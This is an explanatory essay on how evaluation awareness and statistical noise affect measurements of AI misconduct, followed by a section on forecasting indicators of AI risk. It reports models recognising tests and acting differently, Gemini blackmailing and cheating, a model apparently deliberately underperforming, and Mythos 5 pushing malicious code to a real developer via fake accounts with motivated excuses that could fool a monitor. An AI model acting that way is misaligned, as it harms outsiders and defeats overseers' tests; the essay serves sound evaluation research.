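Some of the rise in misconduct probably came from disrupting the model. As a control, the researchers weakened patterns unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. This also increased misconduct, though by less, and every change made the model's output worse. Only the gap between the test-related patterns and the controls is evidence that recognition had been improving the score, and that gap is modest. The effect on the full audit may be smaller still, since the model recognised testing more often than usual in the 200 scenarios.

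*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), from OpenAI, examines where this recognition comes from. Metagaming means reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. The researchers studied versions of o3 from a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests.

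A developer can therefore unintentionally make a model better at recognising tests. This didn't make o3 behave better at that stage. One test asked the model to complete a survey in private and then give a copy of its answers to a safety board that could deny it upgrades. The model increasingly reasoned about who might be checking, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started.

Later training had mixed effects. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% by the time of release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. However, the model may have learned to stop writing its metagaming down rather than to stop metagaming, and OpenAI was still working on how to tell the two apart. In a test of whether the model would deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%.

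### When recognition goes with worse conduct

*Models may behave worse when eval aware*, from Google DeepMind, examines cases in which Gemini misbehaved despite noticing that a scenario was artificial. The researchers used three public tests. In 400 runs, Gemini did office tasks that conflicted with ethics, such as completing a clinic's patient records before an inspection when some data was missing. In 60 runs, it played a guessing game that it could win by cheating. In another 100, it could blackmail an executive who was about to erase it.

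An AI judge read Gemini's full reasoning in each run and rated how clearly Gemini treated the scenario as something other than how it was presented. In runs where this was clear, Gemini acted unethically almost as often as it did overall. Its conduct varied much more with what it took the scenario to be. It misbehaved less when it described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more when it described it as a puzzle to solve or a simulation without consequences.

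This complicates the simple formula, because a model can recognise that a situation is artificial without recognising that someone is testing its conduct. We can add a term for those cases:

observed rate = (share seen as a conduct test × rate) + (share seen as a game × rate) + (share taken as real × rate)

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it treats a session as a conduct test, misbehaves 10% of the time when it treats the session as a game, and 5% of the time when it treats it as real. If it treats 20% of test sessions as conduct tests and another 20% as games, its misbehaviour score is 0% + 2% + 3% = 5%. If the next version treats 30% as conduct tests and 10% as games, its score is 0% + 1% + 3% = 4%. The score falls even though both versions recognise that something is artificial in 40% of sessions and misbehave equally often in real use.

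A score can therefore overestimate or underestimate real misconduct. The Gemini results are a reason to examine bad test results as well as good ones, though people often trust bad results more because they assume a model would only pretend to be good.

Google DeepMind's researchers don't claim to have shown that Gemini misbehaved because it took the task to be a puzzle. Gemini might have been trying to finish the task and called it a puzzle as an excuse. They doubt this, because a model that blackmails someone fails the test whatever reason it gives, so it would gain little by inventing an excuse. An incident at UK AISI later made the question of whether models make such excuses more urgent.

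### UK AISI's analysis of its July incident

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and in one run it submitted malicious code to the project of a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

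Mythos 5 had described the developer as a simulated character. To find out whether this explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was real and unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

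With about four of these edits, Mythos 5, when asked, usually said that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But with all 16 edits, it continued attacking in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25.

The model's claim that the developer was simulated therefore seems to have been more of an excuse than a reason. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about whether the developer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that it was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was an AI, although many human developers have such files.

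This weakens Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini and limits what the formula can do. A model might describe a scenario as a game because that lets it finish the task, without any plan to influence the researchers who read its reasoning. And if a model would attack whether or not it believed its target was real, sorting its runs by what it wrote about the target won't reveal a lower attack rate in real life.

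UK AISI then used its own version of Petri to test eight models in 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
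| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's audit had rated Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 as roughly equal, but the rate here is 60% for Mythos 5 and 8% for Opus 4.8. The true gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its reasoning before the test ended. Still, an average over a thousand varied scenarios can hide a large difference in one kind of situation. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

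The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also recognised the test far more often. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

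The weighted average shows how much recognition would be needed to explain the whole improvement. If Opus 5 never attacked when it recognised the test and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5, it would have had to recognise about 98% of the tests to score 1%. Recognising 70% would have lowered its rate only to 18%. So unless Opus 5 recognised nearly every test, whether or not it wrote this down, something else must have improved too.

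The reasons models gave for stopping are some further evidence that the improvement is real. When the newer Claude models didn't attack, they mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, which suggests they would have attacked more often if it had been easier. This isn't decisive, because a model that recognises a test of its conduct might write the reasons it expects the testers to approve of.

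### What more realistic tests can establish

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, testers can try to make tests harder to recognise. *Petri 2.0* rewrote scenarios to add concrete detail and remove implausible elements, and added an AI system that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite of any that seem unrealistic. Together, the changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested.

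Most of the models Anthropic tested misbehaved about as often after the changes as before. If recognition had been hiding a lot of misconduct, the scores should have got worse. With the rates in the first example above, cutting recognition from 60% to about 32% would raise the observed rate of misconduct from 5.2% to about 7.5%. The result is mildly reassuring, but the researchers also found that some models had overlooked the opportunities to misbehave, which were now less obvious. Noticing fewer opportunities could have cancelled out the effect of less recognition. Anthropic also had no concrete evidence about how much the changes reduced recognition that models don't mention.

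There is a limit to how realistic a scenario can be. Test designers can avoid some clues that it is a test, such as a user who behaves implausibly, but the test itself requires others. For example, a test can't measure whether a model would abuse unusual power unless the scenario gives it some. Google DeepMind's researchers found it very hard to get models to do surprising or concerning things without some drama in the scenario.

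Building tests from real records can make them harder for a model to recognise. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various sessions were to be artificial. The model easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble with those that continued a real work session using real tools. However, most of the text in those sessions was genuine, and a model that paid more attention to the few invented messages at the end might still have recognised the test. UK AISI found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real records from artificial versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

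A model that can recognise a test may not think about being tested while it works. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose of their test, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, compared with 2% in its reasoning during the test. The question may have prompted the suspicion. To know how much recognition affects a score, a developer needs the rate during the test, while the rate from questioning is more useful as a warning of what the model could notice.

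Weakening a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, is most useful when the model has behaved well. If misconduct then appears, the developer learns of a possible danger that the ordinary test missed. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that the reverse is much less informative. If a model misbehaves in a test and improves after such a change, the developer still has little reason to trust it, because the change might have affected its conduct in other ways.

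### Checks against real use

Measuring behaviour in real use avoids most of the problem, because models rarely think they are being tested there. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's conversations with its coding system, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of ordinary traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a later OpenAI finding that a model suggested it was in a simulation 0.76% of the time during internal use. When recognition is that rare, the observed rate of a behaviour is almost the same as the rate that matters, which is the rate without recognition.

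For common kinds of misconduct, complaints and monitoring can help test whether an audit score reflects how a model behaves in real use. If the score for ignoring users' instructions halves between two models that people use for similar work, complaints and monitoring should show a similar drop. If they don't, the developer should question the audit's accuracy.

Anthropic made a limited check of this kind before releasing Opus 4.8 by monitoring how its own staff used the model. The company found attempts to get around a network restriction in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and no openly malicious actions or long-running deception. But staff had used Opus 4.8 less than Mythos Preview before release, so rare behaviour had fewer chances to appear. Ordinary work also seldom puts a model in the extreme situations that an audit simulates.

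Searching more records helps only if the search can find the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three of the four break-ins by Claude models but missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training, found all four and nothing else as severe.

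Even complete records may not be enough if the monitor accepts the model's account of events. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions in one of those break-ins, because the model's reasoning made them seem justified. A monitor that checked the model's actions against its permissions would be harder to fool this way.

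## Telling a small real change from noise

Suppose the developer whose behaviour score fell from 5% to 4% tested each model in 400 situations. The old model misbehaved in 20 of them and the new one in 16, a difference of four. If both models had a true rate of 4.5%, their counts would still differ by at least four in more than half of such tests, because of chance in which situations the testers picked and how each model responded.

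### How many situations a one-point fall takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed how to apply ordinary sampling statistics to AI tests, which most researchers had neglected. He treats the situations in a test as a random sample of all the similar ones that testers could have used. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of *n* independent situations, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is:

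SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 situations, this is 1.09 percentage points for a rate of 5% and 0.98 for a rate of 4%. The errors of the two models combine:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard error of the difference is 1.47 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 2.9 points. If the developer repeated the comparison many times, the measured difference would fall within this margin of the true one about 95% of the time. The measured fall of 1 point is therefore consistent with a true change anywhere from a fall of 3.9 points to a rise of 1.9.

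The developer can also work out in advance how many situations each model needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference (80% power). For a true fall from 5% to 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0859 / 0.0001, or about 6,700 situations per model.

| Situations per model | 95% margin on the difference | Chance of detecting a true fall from 5% to 4% |
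|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 10% |
| 1,000 | ±1.8 points | 19% |
| 2,600 | ±1.1 points | 41% |
| 6,700 | ±0.7 points | 80% |

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a test of a given size can reliably tell from chance, usually with 80% power. With 400 situations and a starting rate of 5%, it is about 3.5 points, which means a drop in the true rate from 5% to about 1.5%. Halving the minimum detectable change takes about four times as many situations.

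The changes that small tests detect also look larger than they are. With 400 situations, a measured fall has to be nearly three points to stand out from chance. If the true fall is one point, any measured fall that stands out will be about three times the true size or more.

Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single rate without a margin of error, so readers often can't check any of this.

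### What widens the margin

These calculations assume that the 400 situations are independent, but testers often write several versions of one scenario. If there are 40 scenarios with ten versions each, the old model's 20 failures might all come from two scenarios. In the extreme case, where a model does the same thing in every version of a scenario, the test has only 40 independent observations and the standard error is √10 (about 3.2) times as large. Miller recommends calculating clustered standard errors, which account for how closely the results within each group agree. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

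Part of the error comes from the models' randomness, since a model may misbehave in a situation once and behave well the next time. Testers can reduce this error by running each situation several times and averaging. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time in a tenth of the situations and never in the others, for an overall rate of 5%. Running each of the 400 situations ten times would cut the standard error from 1.09 points to 0.79, but even unlimited repetition would cut it only to 0.75, because the test would still have just 400 situations. Treating the 4,000 runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.34 points, which is far too small.

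Miller advises against reducing randomness by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its responses are. Lowering it can change the model's behavior, so testers would be measuring something else.

Graders add error too, and recent studies seem to disagree about how much. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges rate 141 responses from four models on a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average rating. In this study and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small, so the correct ones were roughly two to three times as large. But in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that the AI grader caused only 2–16% of the noise.

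The difference probably comes from what they were measuring. Messing wanted to know how safe the responses were, and the answer depends on how strict the grader is. Kaplan compared versions of the same model using the same grader. If the grader is equally strict with both versions, its strictness cancels out when he subtracts one score from the other. A developer comparing its own successive models is therefore less likely to be misled by a strict grader than by one that prefers the style of one of the models.

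More situations won't fix that preference. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, separates the two sources of error, which in simplified form are:

error variance ≈ A/n + B/m

Here *n* is the number of questions, *m* is the number of graders, and *B* measures how much the graders disagree about which model is better. Adding questions shrinks A/n towards zero, but with one grader all of *B* remains. Anand used nine AI judges to score answers to general questions on a scale from 0 to 5, and the smallest difference they could reliably detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points, depending on the set of questions. The median of 60 improvements sampled from published papers was 0.28.

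Asking a judge to choose between two answers, instead of scoring each one, almost eliminated this kind of disagreement. It also introduced a new bias, because an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. Testers can deal with that by showing each pair in both orders.

When misconduct is rare, a grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. An AI grader flagged some of the transcripts, but all the flagged transcripts that the researchers checked by hand were false alarms. If they had relied on the grader, a lower score for a new model could have meant only that the grader wrongly flagged fewer of its transcripts.

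An audit that reports many scores is more likely to produce a false alarm. If it covers 20 traits, none of them has changed, and the scores are independent, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" change at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes two standard corrections. Holm's method requires the strongest of the 20 results to pass a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%, the next strongest a slightly looser one, and so on. At the 0.25% threshold, detecting the fall from 5% to 4% would take about 12,800 situations per model. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among reported changes.

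Combining the 20 scores into one avoids the correction but can hide a real change. Kaplan trained small models on subtly harmful medical advice and ran a preliminary test of seven traits. The overall score didn't change, although two of the traits clearly did. He then measured those two again with new questions. The score for one of them, whether a model declines more power than its task needs, fell 18 points in the preliminary test and 12 on the new questions. Some of that difference is probably regressional Goodhart, because he had picked the trait for its large change.

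### What narrows it

The easiest way to reduce noise is to test both models in the same situations and compare their results on each one. Some situations elicit misbehavior from almost any model and others from hardly any, so using different situations for each model adds noise unrelated to the models.

In this paired comparison, situations in which both models behave well or both misbehave reveal nothing about which is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out. If *d* is the share of situations in which the models behave differently, the standard error of a small difference is approximately:

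SE of the difference ≈ √(d / n)

Suppose that in 2% of situations the old model misbehaves and the new one doesn't, and in 1% the reverse happens. The rate of misbehavior then falls by one point, *d* is 3%, and detecting the fall takes about 2,350 situations. If the rate falls by the same amount but the new model never misbehaves where the old one behaved well, *d* is 1% and about 800 situations are enough. If the two models' failures are unrelated, *d* is 8.6% and the developer needs all 6,700.

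Models can also disagree by chance, which limits how much pairing alone can help. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that in paired comparisons, the randomness of the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question helps a lot. On a test of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or averaging. Pairing reduced this to about 8 points, and adding averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

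Pairing probably helps less in automated audits. Both models can start from the same scenario, but the auditor writes its messages as it goes, so the two models may soon face quite different situations.

The margin also depends on how far the developer wants to generalise. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A developer checking whether an update fixed 400 known problems can run them many times and get a very narrow margin. Claiming that the model behaves better in general requires a wider margin, so a clear difference between two models on the fixed set can become unclear for the wider population.

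Testers can check their estimate of the noise by running the same model twice. Kaplan did this with 40 configurations on 30 questions about self-interest, each in six versions. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points. His 95% intervals wrongly indicated a difference in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. He also gave models 35 requests from HarmBench, a common safety benchmark, and the smallest change he could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points. If a developer reported "no change" from a test that small, it would be very weak evidence that the model's safety had stayed the same.

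### A record with no failures

The standard formula fails when a model never misbehaves during a test. If *p* is 0, the standard error is also 0, which wrongly implies that even ten items without a failure prove the model is perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual methods are unsuitable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. When failures are rare, these methods can be unreliable on larger tests too.

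There is a simple alternative. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can find the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper 95% bound on its true failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a model given 5 million tasks a day would fail 15,000 times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 15 million tests without a failure, three times the number of daily tasks.

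Having no failures is also only slightly better evidence than having one. One failure in 1,000 tests gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.47%, compared with 0.3% for none. If an old model fails three times in 1,000 tests and a new one never does, the improvement could easily be luck. If the models were equally reliable, each of the three failures would be equally likely to come from either, so all three would come from the old model one time in eight.

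In UK AISI's tests after its July incident, Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, while Claude Mythos 5.1 did so once in 300. We can't tell from this which model is safer. If the runs are independent, the upper bound on Opus 5.5's rate is 1%. But the runs covered only 100 scenarios, and if a model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the bound is closer to 3%.

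The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A test designed to provoke misconduct may produce far more of it than ordinary work does, and a model that recognises the test may misbehave less. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound but would not address that possibility.

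### When the measuring instrument changes

A score can also change because the testers measured it differently, even if they think they ran the same test. Kaplan got readings up to about 3 points apart when he ran the same unmodified model on different server instances. A setting that lets a model reason before it answers made a much larger difference. He trained one model on data in which three quarters of the medical advice was harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning on, the two were indistinguishable on the self-interest questions. With reasoning off, the rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower for the model trained on harmful advice. A developer who turned reasoning off between two tests could mistake the effect of the setting for a sudden change in the model.

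Indexes that grade companies have a similar problem, because their publishers revise them between editions. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index added two indicators in its 2026 edition, and OpenAI's score fell by 0.03. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, the score would average 42 grades, and one reviewer lowering one grade by a single step, such as from B to B-, would reduce it by 0.3/42, or about 0.007. About four such changes would produce OpenAI's entire fall. With fewer reviewers per domain, fewer changes would be enough.

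Outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from the new indicators, the reviewers' judgement or OpenAI's conduct, because they can't see the individual grades. To separate these causes, the institute would need the same reviewers to grade both years' evidence using only the 35 shared indicators. Until then, it is safest to treat a movement of a few hundredths as no change.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index publishes enough detail for a better comparison. It scores developers of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, such as how much computing power they used. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, so transparency seems to have risen sharply and then fallen most of the way back.

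Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, attribute much of the rise in 2024 to a change in how the researchers collected information. In 2023 the researchers searched for public documents, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. New indicators don't explain the rise, because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 as the first edition, though it covered 14 developers instead of 10. The improvement was real, since the public learned more, but the researchers partly caused it by asking for the reports.

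The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 36 were revised versions of old ones and 55 were completely new, and the researchers deliberately made several of them stricter. The list of companies changed too. Four of the 13 were new to the index, and their average score was only 21.5. Comparing the same companies in both years removes most of the fall:

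| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine companies in both editions | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven of those that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

About 11 points of the 17-point fall therefore came from changes in which companies the researchers scored. Most of the rest came from Mistral and Anthropic, which submitted reports in 2024 but left the researchers to compile theirs in 2025. Declining to write a report may be a sign of less openness, but it also makes the researchers more likely to miss something, and companies' responses to the draft scores raised the final scores by an average of 9.7 points.

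The overall score for the other seven companies changed by two points, but Meta's fell by 29 and IBM's rose by 31. The two-point change also combines the effects of new indicators with those of changes in the companies' behaviour, and the nine unchanged indicators are too few to separate them.

Disagreement between graders explains very little. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time in 2025, up from about 85% in the earlier editions. Settling every disagreement by coin toss would typically have moved a company's score by less than two points and the overall average by about half a point. However, both graders could have become stricter since the previous year and still agreed with each other.

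*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, notes that the 2025 average was still 4 points higher than in 2023. That comparison is almost meaningless because the indicators, companies and methods changed so much. Some of the evidence of decline doesn't depend on the index. For example, according to Wan and colleagues, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but stopped doing so in 2025.

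Publishers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing scores from both the old and new versions of an indicator for one edition. The difference between the two scores would show how much of a change came from the revision. Artificial Analysis will soon face this problem, because it plans to add bias, privacy and other subjects to its new safety index. It could run both versions on the same models.

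### A detectable change and one that matters

With enough situations, a developer can detect almost any change. Testing each model in about 740,000 situations would let a developer reliably detect a fall from 5% to 4.9%, but hardly anyone would care about a change that small. Medical researchers had the same problem with large trials, which could show that a treatment improved patients' scores even when the improvement was too small for the patients to notice.

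In 1989, Roman Jaeschke, Joel Singer and Gordon Guyatt proposed a threshold now known as the minimal important difference. It is the smallest change in a score that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment if side effects and cost weren't a problem. They estimated it by asking patients with heart and lung disease whether they felt better or worse and comparing the answers with changes in their questionnaire scores. Patients who felt a little better had typically improved by about half a point per question on a seven-point scale.

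A developer could do something similar for common kinds of misconduct by checking, across past models used for similar work, how far the behaviour score had to fall before users reported noticeably fewer deleted files or false claims of success. This wouldn't work for catastrophes, because there are no past cases to compare with the scores. Someone would have to choose the threshold by judgement, and people who disagree about the danger would probably choose different ones.

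Suppose the developer finds that users don't notice a fall of less than two points. With 400 situations per model, a measured fall of one point has a 95% interval from a fall of 3.9 to a rise of 1.9, so the developer can't tell whether the improvement is important, trivial or absent. With 6,700 situations, the interval for the same measured fall is 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the improvement is almost certainly real but too small for users to notice. Even a larger improvement would change the developer's decision only if it made a different option better.

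For severe misconduct, a much smaller change could matter. If the rate at which a model sabotages its developer's safety research fell from three in 10,000 tasks to one in 10,000, two thirds of the sabotage would disappear. Detecting that fall with 80% power would take about 78,000 independent situations per model, roughly 30 times the number of sessions in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.8.

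## How far an indicator can shift an estimate of the risk

Suppose the developer runs enough tests to be sure that its behaviour score fell from 5% to 4%. Someone who had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% might now say 24%, or might not change their estimate at all. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions useful to decision-makers, has a way to measure how much people expect to learn from news like this, and has applied it to dozens of events that might be signs of danger from AI.

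An indicator's informativeness is how much we expect a probability estimate to shift when we learn the indicator's value. FRI calls this measure "value of information", but we avoid that name because decision theorists use it for the expected gain from being able to choose after seeing the information.

### How to calculate informativeness

We can't measure how far an indicator can shift the estimate by averaging the possible changes, because they should always average to zero. Someone who expects to be more worried next year, on average, should already be more worried today.

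Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of ln(1/*x*), where *x* is the probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 25% chance receives a penalty of 1.386 if it happens and 0.288 if it doesn't. By their own estimate, their expected penalty is 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.75 × 0.288, or about 0.562. Someone who knew the future would receive no penalty. Informativeness is the share of the expected penalty that the forecaster would avoid by learning the indicator's value before making the forecast.

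FRI calculates this using the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to measure how far a language model had moved from its starting point. Here it measures how far an estimate moves. If the estimate is *p* before the news and *q* after it, the divergence is:

D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If an event has probability *c*, and the estimate would become *q₁* if it happened and *q₀* if it didn't, then:

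informativeness = (c × D(q₁‖p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀‖p)) / (−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p))

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example in which the estimate of the risk starts at 25% and an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The divergences from the starting estimate are 0.123 and 0.0057 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), so the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029 nats. The maximum possible gain is 0.562 nats, so the event's informativeness is about 5%.

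That may seem low for an event that could cut the estimate by three quarters. But four times out of five the event doesn't happen, and the estimate barely moves. Here are some other events for a person who starts at 25%:

| Chance of the event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 26% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 90% | 24.3% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 5% |
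| 25% | 83% | 5.7% | About 50% |
| 25% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The first row could describe the developer's behaviour score, if the person thought the score equally likely to improve or not and would change their estimate of the risk by one point either way. The score would then be about a hundredth as informative as the event in FRI's example. When changes in the estimate are small, informativeness is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so an indicator that moves the estimate half as far is about a quarter as informative.

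Informativeness measures how much people expect an indicator to change their estimate of the risk, which may differ from how much it should change it. For example, every indicator scores zero for someone who has decided never to change their estimate.

### Looking for the most informative events

FRI wanted to know whether careful interviews could find better indicators than the questions people already forecast online. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters (generalists with excellent records at short-term prediction) and 21 experts on AI and extreme risks. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate.

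The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the team choose a shorter list, and then about 20 minutes on each question that remained. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the extinction risk if it happened. They did the same for popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. In the end, the team could compare 13 questions from the interviews with 10 popular ones. These are some of the average scores:

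| Event | Source | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI systems unintentionally kill over a million people, and experts think the response has barely reduced the risk of a repeat | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system because it seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
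| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Popular | 0.28% |
| By 2030, an AI system passes a particular version of the Turing test | Popular | 0.27% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025). This is a good reason to choose indicators deliberately. But the sites don't select questions for informativeness, so beating them isn't very hard, and the interview questions still averaged only about 1.2%.

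The two highest scores each depend heavily on one person. For the event in which AI systems stop people from voting or travelling, one superforecaster scored 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without this person's score, the average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because one unusual person among eight might represent a real minority in a larger group. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two questions, so the exact ranking means very little.

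A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried about AI, answered some of the same questions. The most informative question for them was whether the world would still lack a broadly capable AI system with good evidence of alignment in 2070. It scored 14.7%, though only six experts answered it. It scored 0.37% among the superforecasters, and on average this outcome would have made them less worried, perhaps because they thought it would mean nobody had built a system that capable.

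The experts also expected to learn far more from later events. Questions due by 2030 had an average informativeness of 0.63%, compared with 5.9% for those due between 2040 and 2070. The most informative answers may therefore come too late to use as an early warning.

Several indicators together can shift an estimate much further than one. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of four high-scoring events, two that might happen by 2030 and two by 2050. Their average estimate of the extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10% if all four happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

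That average of 0.94% is a reason for caution about the method, because it had been only 0.25% in the main survey in July 2023. By the survey on combinations in early 2024, one superforecaster had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events between the surveys might explain this, or that thinking through the combinations might have changed people's minds. If thinking harder can by itself quadruple an estimate, its effect could easily be larger than that of most indicators.

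### A search for events that would settle the disagreement

An indicator could also be useful by reducing disagreement about the risk. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They asked participants for the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

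The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Afterwards, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, but they agreed little more than before. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4, so some of the fall had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments.

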